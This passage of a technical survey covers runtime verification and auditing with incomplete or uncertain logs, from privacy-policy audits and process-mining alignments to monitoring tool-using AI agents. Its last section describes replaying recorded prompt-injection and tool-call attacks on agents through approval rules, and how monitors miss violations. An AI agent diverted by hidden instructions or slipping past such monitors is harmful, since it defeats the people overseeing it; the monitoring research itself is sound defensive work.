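*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods. One bounds the robustness of the whole formula. The other gives looser bounds but traces a predicted violation to the formula's atomic statements, which can help an engineer see which part of the requirement is at risk. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) calculates the lowest robustness over all predicted trajectories within the error bounds, and a negative value triggers a safety override.

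### When conditions differ from the calibration data

If the calibration runs come from a simulator without wind, the prediction errors may be much larger outdoors. In that case q would be too small, and nothing in the calculation would show it.

Zhao and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how much the two distributions of runs can differ. One measure of this difference is total variation distance, the greatest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most 0.05, the coverage can fall by at most 5 percentage points, so an engineer who needs 90% can calibrate for 95%. If the distance may be 0.1 or more, no finite margin guarantees 90%. The limit is often unknown, however, and Zhao and colleagues let the user choose it.

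In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead learn STL formulas from data by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble those in deployment. For example, if night runs make up 10% of the calibration data but 50% of runs in deployment, each night run gets a weight of 5 and each day run about 0.56. The correction works if only the mix of conditions has changed. It cannot help with conditions missing from the calibration data, or if errors at night have grown.

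### Propositions labelled by a language model

A monitor for conversations has to obtain propositions from text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, a tool by Cohen, Havelund and colleagues that turns messages into propositions and checks them against past-time LTL. The RV 2026 programme lists another tool by the same researchers, DejaVuGuard.

Labelling errors can hide violations as well as cause false alarms. Suppose an assistant must not disclose private data before verifying the user's identity, but does so after 20 messages without verification. If the labeller wrongly detects verification in 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, the monitor misses the violation with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

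A check can also go wrong when an answer is missing. *LogiDebrief* (2025) checks calls against STL formulas and prompts a language model to decide whether a particular action occurred. Another function looks up addresses from the call on a map, but it returns "true" if it receives no address, so the check passes when the model fails to find the address in the conversation. Returning "unknown" would avoid this error.

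Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, measured how accurately language models label propositions. Their method, TRAC, has a model label each step and then uses formula progression, the rewriting technique from the previous section, to calculate the verdict. They tested six models on logs from three text-based environments rather than on chats:

| Environment | Labelling accuracy |
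|---|---|
| Delivering packages by truck | 77–79% |
| Cooking a meal | 87–99% |
| Carrying out science experiments | 98–99% |

On the delivery task, the largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. The models may therefore have made the same mistakes, in which case a second model would be a poor check on the first.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's definite verdicts are correct if the labels are perfect. Even if labels are 98% accurate, a run with 50 of them has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, assuming errors are independent, although many errors do not affect the verdict. A single wrong label can also cause a permanent false verdict of "violated". One version of TRAC therefore restarts after each definite verdict, which lets it detect later violations but does not correct the earlier mistake.

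Despite these errors, TRAC with a small labelling model detected violations more accurately than large models that judged the whole log directly. Giving the large models the correct labels did not reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble tracking the order of events as well as recognizing them. In a separate test with artificial traces, smaller models became less accurate when two relevant events were about 10 steps apart, and eventually did little better than chance.

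A conversation monitor can also track whether earlier statements still stand. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to classify each utterance as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supporting or revising a claim. A separate program records which claims depend on which others. If a speaker withdraws a claim, the program can find every conclusion that depended on that claim. It can also check whether a new reply relies on abandoned claims.

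This raised the accuracy of five language models from 46–95% to 94–98% on questions about facts that had changed during a conversation. The benchmark supplied the updates in structured form, so these figures measure the models' answers but not the labelling. When GPT-4o had to extract the updates from the text, the method still did better than a system that retrieved relevant passages. The guarantee covers only the recorded dependencies, so if the labelling model misses a withdrawal, the program may accept a reply that relies on the withdrawn claim.

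## Auditing policies against incomplete logs

Hospitals and banks log who sent which records to whom, and auditors compare these logs with privacy rules, often long after the event. A typical rule lets a hospital disclose a patient's data only after the patient has consented. If the log contains a disclosure but no consent, either the patient never consented or the consent entry is missing.

### Policies about people, records and amounts

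In LTL, "Ana consented" and "Ben consented" are separate propositions with nothing in common. A hospital with 10,000 patients and 500 possible recipients would need 5 million of them for consents alone. First-order temporal logic instead uses predicates with arguments, such as consent(x, r) for "patient x consents to disclosures to recipient r", and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). The rule then takes one formula:

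G ∀x, r (disclose(x, r) → once consent(x, r))

Conditions on amounts work the same way. For example, transfer(c, a) ∧ a > 2000 selects every customer c who transfers more than $2,000. Policies can also contain time limits like those of MTL.

A variable in a policy can have infinitely many possible values, such as every message anyone could write, so a program can't try them one by one. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, therefore require every quantifier to come with a condition that only finitely many values meet and that a program can use to find them. For example, a program can read patients' names from a message's tags but can't list every conceivable message about a patient, so it must look up the sent messages in the log before reading their tags. A quick check of the policy's text before any audit shows whether there is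 a workable order for these steps.

### Two readings of a missing entry

Under the closed-world reading, anything absent from the log did not happen. Under the open-world reading, it may have happened. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's medication list to a clinic on day 7, and an auditor examines the log on day 10:

| What the auditor has | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| The disclosure, but no consent | violation | unknown |
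| The disclosure, and a consent form from day 2 that turned up later | compliant | compliant |
| The disclosure, and proof that the consent register is complete and has no entry | violation | violation |
| No disclosure at all | compliant so far | unknown |

The consent form reverses the closed-world verdict, while the open-world verdict only becomes definite.

Ordinary monitors for such policies use the closed-world reading. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes one such monitor, MonPoly, which works with finite tables of facts for each moment and treats any fact not in them as false.

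Some closed-world verdicts are reliable even if entries are missing, provided the log contains no false entries. As with the approvals and transfers discussed earlier, a "compliant" verdict is reliable if the log can lose only consents, and a "violation" verdict is reliable if the log can lose only disclosures. When patients can withdraw consent, a missing withdrawal has the same effect as a missing disclosure.

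If the hospital must also confirm every consent by letter, a consent missing from the log can cause a false alarm about a disclosure or hide a failure to send the letter, so neither a verdict of violation nor one of compliance is reliable.

An auditor can also choose a reading for each fact separately. Garg and colleagues represent a log as a table that marks every basic fact as true, false or unknown. They list four reasons for a fact to be unknown:

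- It depends on human judgement, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious.
- It concerns the future.
- Another site stores it. The log of sent messages may be in one place and the list of each patient's doctors in another.
- The log may omit entire moments in the past, so nobody can confirm that a condition held at all times.

### Reducing a policy to its open questions

Garg and colleagues' algorithm, called reduce, takes a policy and a log and returns a "residual" policy, which contains only what the log leaves open. It works through the formula as follows:

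1. Replace each basic fact with true or false if the log settles it, and leave it in place otherwise.
2. For "and" and "or", reduce both sides.
3. For "for all", find every case in the log that meets the quantifier's condition, reduce the rest of the formula for each one, and join the results with "and". Add a copy of the original formula for cases that may still turn up.
4. For "there is", do the same but join the results with "or".

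The auditor runs the algorithm again on the residual policy whenever the log grows or somebody supplies a judgement.

One example is a rule that when patients request their own information, someone from the records department must send it as soon as feasible and within 30 days. At first, the log covers days 1, 3 and 7 and contains only Alice's day 3 request for her medical record. The residual policy requires a suitable reply to Alice by day 33 and applies the original rule to any other request.

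The log then grows to include a message that Bob, from the records department, sent to Alice on day 11. The program can't tell what the message contains or when a reply was feasible. It therefore returns three questions for a person to answer:

- Does the message contain Alice's medical record?
- Was it infeasible to reply on day 3?
- Was it infeasible to reply on day 7?

The residual policy also allows for another reply before the deadline, and for moments before day 11 that do not yet appear in the log. If the auditor decides that a reply was feasible on day 7, Bob's message came too late, and only an unlogged reply from day 7 or earlier could still satisfy the rule.

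Garg and colleagues prove that each round of reduction ends, that the residual policy has the same verdict as the original on every extension of the log, and that it refers only to facts the log leaves unknown. Formula progression also rewrites a requirement, but it processes events in order, while reduction can use a fact about the past whenever it arrives.

Like evaluation with three-valued truth tables, the algorithm can fail to decide a formula that is always true, such as "the purpose is treatment, or it is not". But the residual policy shows that both halves concern the same fact, so a further logical check could establish that the formula is true.

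### Closing the log

Garg and colleagues add two simplification rules for when the auditor has collected everything there is to collect. Because no further cases can turn up, any "for all" left in the residual policy becomes true and any "there is" becomes false.

These rules amount to the closed-world reading. In the medication list example, this step changes the residual policy from "there is an earlier consent" to "false", so the program reports a violation. If the log is incomplete, this report can be a false alarm, and the rule for "for all" can hide violations in disclosures that nobody logged.

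If the log covers all facts that need no human judgement, the algorithm reduces the policy to true, false, or a set of conditions that people must judge, joined by "and" and "or". If the log is complete only up to the present, the algorithm reports every violation in the first audit round after it occurs, provided the policy refers only to the past and needs no human judgement. A result of "true" then means only that no violation has occurred so far.

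### How much of a health-privacy law a program can check

The Privacy Rule under the US health law HIPAA contains 84 clauses about disclosing health information. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues had earlier translated them into logic, along with the corresponding parts of a financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA). Garg and colleagues estimate how many of the basic facts in each clause a program can settle without human help:

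| Share of basic facts settled automatically | Clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| Less than 80% | 43 |

These figures count facts in the text of the law, not decided cases. A clause with nine facts that can be checked automatically and one that needs human judgement falls in the middle row, but every disclosure under it could still need a person's attention.

The estimates also depend on how much the auditor trusts the labels in the log. Garg and colleagues assume that the sender tags each message with its purpose and the kinds of data it contains, but they acknowledge that the tags may be wrong. An employee who opens a celebrity's file out of curiosity can label the purpose "treatment". In a later overview, *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues leave the purpose of a disclosure to a human expert, which is safer but gives the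 auditor more to do.

### Running time

For a given policy, the running time of `reduce` grows at most polynomially with the size of the log, although a complicated policy can make the exponent large. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) used an implementation to check simulated logs for compliance with the HIPAA rule and found it fast enough for practical use.

Much of the work is searching the log repeatedly for earlier events. Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues avoid some of these searches in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*. Their monitor, précis, keeps running summaries, for example of who has consented so far, and searches the log only where a summary would be infinite. On artificial logs and selected HIPAA clauses, it was 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast as a program very similar to reduce. On GLBA clauses, where it could summarize only four of the nine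 conditions about the past, it was at most 1.5 times as fast. The summaries took up to 2.2 GB of memory for a log of 13,000 entries.

To achieve this speed, précis assumes that the log is complete at every moment it covers. A summary of who has consented treats everyone else as not having consented, so the monitor may use it to report a violation before a missing consent form turns up.

Organizations with very large logs can also divide the work among many computers. *Checking System Compliance by Slicing and Monitoring Logs* (Harvan, Basin and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to do this by splitting the log into slices. For the consent rule, one slice could contain all entries about one patient, because entries about other patients don't affect the verdict. Incomplete entries make slicing harder, because a disclosure that is missing the patient's name could belong to any slice, and a sound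 monitor would have to consider it in all of them.

### Logs that contradict each other

Large systems often record the same action in several places, and the records may disagree. Suppose the patient portal's log contains Ana's consent, but the records office, which should list the same consents, has no entry for it. Chowdhury and colleagues note that Basin, Klaedtke and others extended their monitoring algorithm to incomplete and inconsistent logs by adding a third truth value. Basin and colleagues' policy language also lets policy writers refer explicitly to missing knowledge. With such a language, a hospital could treat an unknown consent as a violation for psychotherapy notes but only request a follow-up for appointment times.

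How to combine two logs depends on the kinds of error they can contain:

| Rule | Ana's consent | Reliable if |
|---|---|---|
| One log is enough | given | neither log contains false entries, and no real entry is missing from both |
| Both logs must contain it | not given | neither log is missing a real entry, and no false entry is in both |
| Disagreement means unknown | unknown | at least one log is right about each fact |

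The last rule makes the weakest assumption. If the logs agree and one of them is right, so is the other, and if they disagree, the monitor doesn't choose between them. The other two rules always give an answer, but the engineer must know whether the logs lose entries or contain false ones. All three rules assume that a missing entry means the event didn't happen. If the records office's system was down that day, a missing entry in its log doesn't contradict the portal's log.

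Contradictions also affect the reduction algorithm, which assumes that later information can settle an unknown fact but never reverse a settled one. The algorithm drops settled facts from the residual policy, so if the first log shows a consent and a second one contradicts it, the auditor has to start again from the original policy.

### Whether open-world audits leave too much undecided

One objection to the open-world reading is that it leaves auditors with too many open cases. If each of 1,000 disclosures needs two human judgements, the program returns 2,000 questions. An organization that must pass an audit by a fixed date may prefer the closed-world reading, which gives a verdict on every fact that doesn't require human judgement.

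The residual policy is a more useful reply than a plain "unknown" because the auditor can see from it what evidence to look for. In the medication list example, the program has already established that the clinic isn't the patient's doctor, so the auditor only needs to look for a consent given before the disclosure. One piece of evidence can also settle several questions. Datta and colleagues explain that privacy laws contain both permissions and restrictions, and that a disclosure needs only one of the permissions but must respect all the restrictions. Once the auditor confirms one permission, there is no need to check the others.

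An employee can run the algorithm before sending a record, using a log that includes the planned disclosure. The residual policy then lists the conditions to check while there is still time to ask the patient for consent.

This reply is convincing when the evidence exists. It is weaker when consent was never given, because failing to find a record does not prove that there was no consent. The case stays open until someone confirms that the consent register is complete. It is therefore better to treat the log as complete for one kind of fact at a time than for all of them at once. If the consent register is reliable, the auditor can treat a missing consent as "not given" and still leave open whether unrecorded disclosures took place.

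Auditors may not have time to answer every question that remains. Datta and colleagues describe a method for choosing how many actions of each type to inspect, where the types might be accesses to celebrities' records and accesses to other patients' records. After each round of auditing, the method shifts the inspection budget towards the choices that kept the organization's losses low. Over many rounds, the average loss approaches that of the best fixed division of the budget, even if employees know the method and adapt to it. The gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

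Bichhawat, Fredrikson and Yang (2021), in *Automating Audit with Policy Inference*, try to reduce the number of questions by inferring rules that a program can apply in later audits. They prove that for a broad class of attribute-based policies, the inferred rules eventually cover the whole policy and make manual audits unnecessary. In tests with synthetic medical records and the HIPAA rule, this happened quickly. Such rules can replace recurring judgements, such as whether a blood test counts as treatment, but no general rule can determine whether a particular patient consented if the log doesn't record it.

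## Comparing uncertain event logs with process models

Auditors check whether an organization broke a rule. In process mining, the analysis of logs from routine work such as loan applications or hospital stays, analysts also measure how far each case strayed from the intended procedure. A case is one run of the process, such as one application, and its trace contains the events recorded for it. Conformance checking compares the trace with a model of the process and calculates a deviation score, which is zero if the trace fits the model.

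### Alignments and Declare

An alignment steps through the trace and a run of the model side by side. If both have the same activity next, they advance together at no cost. Otherwise, the alignment either deletes an event from the trace or inserts a step of the model that the trace lacks. Each deletion or insertion usually costs 1. An optimal alignment has the lowest total cost.

Many process models spell out every permitted order of activities. Declare is a language for looser models. A Declare model is a set of temporal constraints, and it permits every trace that satisfies them all, as *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) explains. Two common constraints are:

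- Response(payment, receipt): a receipt follows every payment at some later point.
- Precedence(payment, receipt): a payment comes before any receipt.

The constraints are LTL formulas for finite traces, so a finished case with no receipt after its payment violates the first constraint. A monitor of a running system could not yet report a violation, because the receipt might still arrive.

Suppose the trace is "order, payment". One optimal alignment inserts a receipt (≫ means that this side does not advance):

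| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | order | payment | ≫ |
| Model | order | payment | receipt |

Inserting a receipt has a cost of 1. Deleting the payment also has a cost of 1, because a case without payments or receipts satisfies both constraints. An analyst can break such ties by setting different costs. If payments come from reliable bank records, the analyst might set the cost of deleting one to 5, which makes inserting a receipt the only lowest-cost repair.

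*DeclareAligner* (Casas-Ramos, Lama and Mucientes, 2025) speeds up the search by trying only changes that help repair a violated constraint. On 8,054 test problems, it was much faster than earlier programs. *Efficient Conformance Checking of Rich Data-Aware Declare Specifications (Extended)* (Casas-Ramos, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) adds conditions on data and checks them with an SMT solver. One of its constraints requires confirmation of a delivery within 3 days of shipping for packages under 10 kg in a certain region, and within 10 days otherwise.

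### A graded cost instead of a verdict

Suppose a model requires a separate receipt after each payment and before the next. A true-or-false verdict is the same for a case missing one receipt and a case missing ten. Their alignment costs are 1 and 10, and an alignment that inserts the missing receipts also shows where each one should have been.

However, the alignment cost measures how much a trace must change to fit the model, not how much harm a deviation causes. With standard costs, a transfer without approval has a cost of 1, while ten superfluous reminders have a cost of 10. Converting the cost to a fitness score can make a serious violation look even smaller. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) gives the usual formula for fitness, which is 1 minus the ratio of the optimal alignment's cost to the worst possible cost. If the worst alternative is to delete all 100 events of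 a case, one missing approval gives a fitness of 0.99. For a rule that nobody may break, checking whether the cost is zero is more useful than calculating a score.

### Strong and weak uncertainty

*Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst, 2020) extends alignments to logs that record what is uncertain about each event. Under strong uncertainty, the log contains a set or range of possible values, and under weak uncertainty it also contains their probabilities.

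| Uncertain part | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | payment or refund | payment 0.7, refund 0.3 |
| Time | between 9:00 and 17:00 | a probability distribution over times |
| Case | application 12 or 15 | 12 with probability 0.9, 15 with 0.1 |
| Occurrence | may not have happened | happened with probability 0.6 |

Two events with overlapping time ranges may have happened in either order.

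A realization is one possible version of the trace, with a single value for each uncertain part and each doubtful event either kept or dropped. In a medical example from Pegoraro and colleagues, a patient reports night sweats on day 5 that may not have been a symptom. A test on day 8 finds a low platelet count with two possible causes, which are separate activities in the log. An enlarged spleen developed sometime between days 4 and 10, and the patient joined a clinical trial on day 12. These four entries have ten realizations.

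Realizations are completions built only from recorded events. An event that never reached the log therefore counts as a deviation, as it does under the closed-world reading of an audit log. If the company issued a receipt but lost the record, the trace "order, payment" still has one deviation. An analyst who suspects such a loss can add a receipt after the payment and mark it as doubtful. The trace then has no deviations if the receipt existed and one if it did not.

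### The lowest and highest cost

The lowest cost of an uncertain case is the smallest optimal alignment cost among its realizations, and the highest cost is the largest. Suppose a log records an order on Monday and both a payment and a receipt on Tuesday, without times of day, and the model consists of the two constraints above.

| Realization | Optimal cost | Example of a cheapest repair |
|---|---|---|
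| order, payment, receipt | 0 | none needed |
| order, receipt, payment | 2 | delete the receipt and insert one after the payment |

In the second realization, any single change leaves either a receipt with no earlier payment or a payment with no later receipt. The lowest cost is therefore 0 and the highest is 2, so the log does not show whether the case complied. The case would definitely have complied if the highest cost were 0, and definitely not if the lowest were above 0.

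Calculating the bounds by listing every realization soon becomes impractical, since 20 events with two possible activities each have over a million realizations. For the lower bound, Pegoraro and colleagues instead build a "behavior net", a small model that can produce exactly the realizations of one case. One search then finds the realization and the run of the process model that fit each other best. The upper bound is the worst of the best alignments across all realizations, so they still list the realizations to find it.

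The method was tested on logs of 100 artificial traces from random models. In the accuracy tests, 30% of the events were altered, and then up to 16% were made uncertain. When the alterations were duplicate events, marking 16% of events as doubtful reduced the lowest cost by 31%, because the search could drop some of the duplicates. Adding a second possible activity to some events raised the highest cost but hardly changed the lowest, since a random activity was rarely the one the model required.

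In the speed tests, 5% of events were uncertain. For models with 20 steps and all three kinds of uncertainty (activity, time and occurrence), listing the realizations took about 1,000 times as long as using the behavior net. The number of realizations grew exponentially with the share of uncertain events and with the size of the model, because larger models produce longer traces.

Finding an optimal alignment can be hard even for an exact trace. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, study this problem for Petri nets, in which tokens move through a network to show which steps can come next. The problem is PSPACE-complete if each place in the network holds at most one token, and NP-complete even for process trees, a much simpler kind of model. It can be solved in polynomial time for a class of models without parallel steps.

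Pegoraro and colleagues also examined two cases from the intensive care unit of an Italian hospital:

- In one case, the log gave only the date of the triage. The cost was 0 if triage came directly after the patient's arrival, and 2 if it came after the patient had left.
- In the other, four events had no time at all, three of them steps of a radiology exam. Staff knew that these events had to fall between triage and discharge. The cost ranged from 0 to 6, with the highest figure for an exam whose steps happened in reverse order.

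The worst case printed for the second patient places the radiology request after the start of a consultation, but the exact timestamps of these two events show the opposite order, so the true maximum may not be 6. Both worst cases make no medical sense, because the bounds cover everything the timestamps allow, however unlikely. A narrower time range for the triage would remove the worst case for the first patient.

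### Searching with confidence values

Felli, Gianola and colleagues (2022), in *Conformance Checking with Uncertainty via SMT (Extended Version)*, let an SMT solver choose the realization and the alignment together. They attach a confidence value between 0 and 1 to each event and to each of its possible activities. These values measure trust in the record and are not probabilities. The method works as follows:

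1. Set a maximum length for the run of the model. For each position in the run, create variables for the step taken, the tokens and the data.
2. For each recorded event, create variables for its activity, time, data and position, and for whether to drop it.
3. Add constraints so that the run obeys the model, the chosen values lie within the recorded ranges, and the order of events agrees with their times.
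4. Let d(i, j) be the cost of aligning the first i events with the first j steps of the run. Define each d(i, j) from the costs of shorter alignments, and ask the solver to minimize the cost of the whole alignment.

The main cost scheme assigns a penalty of (1 − c) + (1 − p) to an event with confidence c whose chosen activity has confidence p. Matching the event to the model costs this penalty. Dropping the event as something that never happened costs c and is allowed only if c is below 1. Accepting it as a real deviation costs 1 plus the penalty.

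Suppose the model requires exactly "order, payment, receipt", and the log contains a certain order, a certain payment and a receipt with confidence 0.4. Matching the receipt costs 0.6. Dropping it costs 0.4, but the solver would then have to insert a receipt at a cost of 1, for a total of 1.4, so it keeps the recorded one. If the log contains a second receipt with confidence 0.4, accepting it as a deviation costs 1.6 and dropping it costs 0.4, so the solver drops it, even though it is no less certain than the first.

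One printed formula multiplies the cost of a deletion by the penalty instead of by 1 plus the penalty, so deleting a perfectly certain event would have zero cost. The cost definition and the correctness proof use the right factor.

The solver does not need to list realizations, so it can handle an amount that lies anywhere between 1 and 6.5, even though such an amount has infinitely many realizations. Without the confidence values, it returns the lowest cost as Pegoraro and colleagues define it. The problem is NP-complete. Felli and colleagues provide a prototype but report no running times.

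### Probabilities in the log

Software that recognizes activities in video gives a probability for each possible activity. Cohen and Gal (2021), in *Uncertain Process Data with Probabilistic Knowledge*, object that reducing such data to upper and lower bounds throws information away. Bogdanov, Cohen and Gal (2022), in *Conformance Checking Over Stochastically Known Logs*, therefore use the probabilities in the cost. Matching an event to an activity with probability p costs

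1 − e^(1 − 1/p).

This is 0 for p = 1, about 0.22 for p = 0.8, 0.63 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.2. Each insertion or deletion adds a penalty of 1. A shortest-path algorithm then finds the alignment with the lowest total penalty.

The method was tested on Dutch loan applications and on purchase orders from a paint company. Each log supplied 100 traces, of which 15 were used to learn a model and the other 85 were given random alternative activities. As the share of uncertain events rose, the lowest cost fell, because more realizations gave more chances of a good fit. The probability-based cost rose, because even correct matches now added to it.

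That second effect makes the cost hard to interpret, because the cost then combines deviation from the model with doubt about the record. If a case of ten events complies fully but the camera software gives each correct activity a probability of only 0.55, matching all ten costs about 5.6. That is more than the cost of 5 for an exact record with five missing steps.

The probability of compliance is easier to interpret. In the example of the order, payment and receipt, suppose the payment came first with probability 0.7. The case then complied with probability 0.7, and its expected cost is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If the events are independent and in a known order, a program can calculate this probability for a Declare model without listing realizations. It only has to update the probability of each automaton state after each event, much as the methods based on hidden Markov models do.

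Another shortcut is to examine only the most probable realizations. *Ranking the Top-K Realizations of Stochastically Known Event Logs* (Lepsien, 2024) describes how to rank them, also assuming that events are independent. However, a few realizations may cover little of the total probability. If there are 20 events and the most likely activity for each has a probability of 0.95, the most probable realization has a probability of only 36%.

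Alignments can also serve to reconstruct what happened. *Alignment-based conformance checking over probabilistic events* (2022) sets trust in the data against trust in the model with an adjustable threshold, ε. *Process-aware Human Activity Recognition* (2024) applies the method to sensor data. A match with probability p costs −ln p, an insertion −ln ε, and a deletion the sum of the two. Suppose a sensor reports "picks up cup" with probability 0.6 and "puts down cup" with 0.4, but the model requires the person to put the cup down next:

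| Threshold ε | Cost of accepting "puts down" | Cost of keeping "picks up" as a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 5.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

With the low threshold, the process model takes precedence over the more likely reading. This often improves accuracy when people follow the procedure. *DDTR* (2025) reports that reconstruction with a process model had worked better in earlier research than taking the most likely activity at each step. It trains a diffusion model, a type of AI best known for generating images, for the same task.

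### Probabilities in the model

Some processes allow exceptions, so a constraint that every case must satisfy would be too strict. A probabilistic Declare constraint consists of a formula, a comparison sign and a number, for example

(Response(payment, receipt), ≥, 0.95).

A constraint can require a receipt after every payment with a probability of at least 0.95. *Enjoy the Silence* (2023) defines a process as satisfying this constraint if the traces with a receipt after every payment have a total probability of at least 0.95. The constraint applies to the process as a whole, so a single case without a receipt does not violate it. According to *Temporal Logics Over Finite Traces with Uncertainty (Technical Report)* (2019), a program can learn such constraints from past cases by using the share of traces that satisfy a formula as the formula's probability.

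The earlier bounds on combined probabilities apply to several constraints together. When the log is uncertain too, the share of cases that satisfy a single constraint becomes a range. Suppose that of 100 cases, 93 certainly have their receipts in order, 4 may have and 3 certainly do not. The share is then between 93% and 97%, so the log does not show whether the process meets its 95% target.

*Stochastic Alignments* (2025) also puts the probabilities in the model, but matches individual traces to it.

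### Why the cheapest repair is not evidence

*Aligning Data-Aware Declarative Process Models and Event Logs* (Bergami, Maggi and colleagues, 2021) describes alignments both as a measure of deviation and as a source of optimal repairs. An optimal repair may not match the events that actually occurred. For the trace "order, payment", one optimal repair adds a receipt, which implies that a receipt existed, and the other deletes the payment, which implies that there was no payment. Raising the penalty for deleting a payment leaves only the first repair optimal, but it gives the analyst no new evidence about whether the receipt existed.

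The search is also biased towards compliance by design, because it looks for the permitted run closest to the record. If an employee makes a transfer without approval, the smallest repair may be to insert an approval. Every repaired trace fits the model, so an auditor who checked only repaired traces would never find a violation. Using the model to reject the likelier reading of a sensor carries the same risk, because the rejected reading may be evidence of a real violation.

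An auditor can still use a repair, like a residual policy, to decide what evidence to look for. Until that evidence is found, the original trace should stay in the log, with the approval marked at most as an event that may have happened.

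## Judging AI agents from the records of their runs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a payment system. The model chooses each call, so the same agent may ask for approval in one run and not in the next. An auditor depends on the log to find out which happened.

### What an agent log holds and lacks

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, survey 90 studies. Agent logs usually contain the model's prompts and replies, and the arguments and result of each tool call, often with times and costs. Fewer contain the agent's plans and reasons, or the permissions under which it acted. When one agent delegates a task to another, each may leave a detailed log, but the logs often don't record which request led to which action.

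These omissions occur because a few lines of code around a tool can record every call and its result, but a permission enters the log only if somebody connects it to the action. Logging code inside the agent's software records the context of a call but misses whatever happens outside that software. A recorder at the edge of the system, for instance on the network, catches more of these outside actions but often cannot link them to a task, and few systems combine the two methods.

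Processing a log later does not restore missing evidence. Some tools reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is only an inference. Converting logs to a common format does not guarantee that their entries mean the same thing. A "tool call" might be a request by the agent in one log and a completed action in another.

### What a temporal rule needs

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives an exact condition for when a log is good enough. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives when the agent produces trace τ, and let b(τ) be the correct answer to the auditor's question. An exact monitor exists if and only if, for all traces τ and τ′ that can occur,

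obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

This is the earlier point about disagreeing completions, but an engineer can apply it to the design of a log before the agent runs.

Checking the rule that no payment may happen without an earlier approval, for example, requires a log that contains the approval itself, from whoever gave it. Model output that mentions an approval is not evidence that anyone gave one. The log must also connect the approval to the particular payment, or approval for one task will look like approval for another.

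Finally, the log must distinguish attempted payments from completed ones. If a safety system blocks an unapproved payment, the agent has broken a rule against attempting one, but no unapproved payment has taken place. A monitor that treats the attempt as a permanent violation, and blocks whenever it reports a violation, will also stop later approved payments.

Filtering can also change a verdict. Suppose a rule requires approval within the last six events. If a filter removes diagnostic messages before the monitor counts events, an approval that is too old can appear recent enough.

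### Five rules replayed over recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well such rules work on existing logs. They replayed three public collections through MonPoly, the monitor described earlier for policies with data. AgentDojo contains runs in which instructions hidden in an agent's input are meant to divert it from its task. STAC contains 483 attacks built from tool calls that look harmless individually. R-Judge contains agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

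The five rules require approval before an agent deletes or cancels something, switches off a protection, moves money, sends data out, or changes a setting or device. A program assigned tool calls to these classes of action by keywords in the tools' names.

| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
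| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo detection results come from replaying recorded runs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so they show what the rules would have flagged, not whether blocking those calls would have stopped an attack. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, which would have left time to intervene. Across the 22 models with undefended runs in AgentDojo, the detection rate ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%, and the rate of alarms on harmless runs ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%.

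At these rates, if 1 run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs people should review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

### Why the rules detect only risky actions

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval event, and only 6 STAC attacks and 2 R-Judge records do. The rules' exception for actions with an earlier approval therefore almost never applies, and each rule in effect just flags a risky type of action. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, where legitimate work also consists of moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

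None of the three collections has timestamps either, so they cannot be used to test rules with time limits. The researchers wrote their own logs to show that MonPoly can, for example, accept an export 12 hours after consent and reject one after 48 hours. This shows what the language can express, but not how often agents break such rules.

In the first version of the study, a single labelling error caused the program to miss many violations. The keyword "ack", meant to match acknowledgements, also matched tool names that contained "slack", so the program counted 595 such calls as approvals. Because it accepted any earlier approval in a run, whatever it was for, each of these calls suppressed every later alarm in its run. Correcting the error raised detection on tasks in the messaging service Slack from 40.3% to 63.9%.

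More context in the log helps. For bank transfers, the researchers replaced the general rule with one that raises an alarm only if the recipient does not appear in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The new rule can only remove alarms, so the evidence that it helps is that it removed a much larger share of the false alarms (45%) than of the correct ones (about 12%). This test had only 25 harmless banking runs, but across 700 such runs from all models, the rule removed 75 false alarms.

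### Runs in which nobody can approve anything

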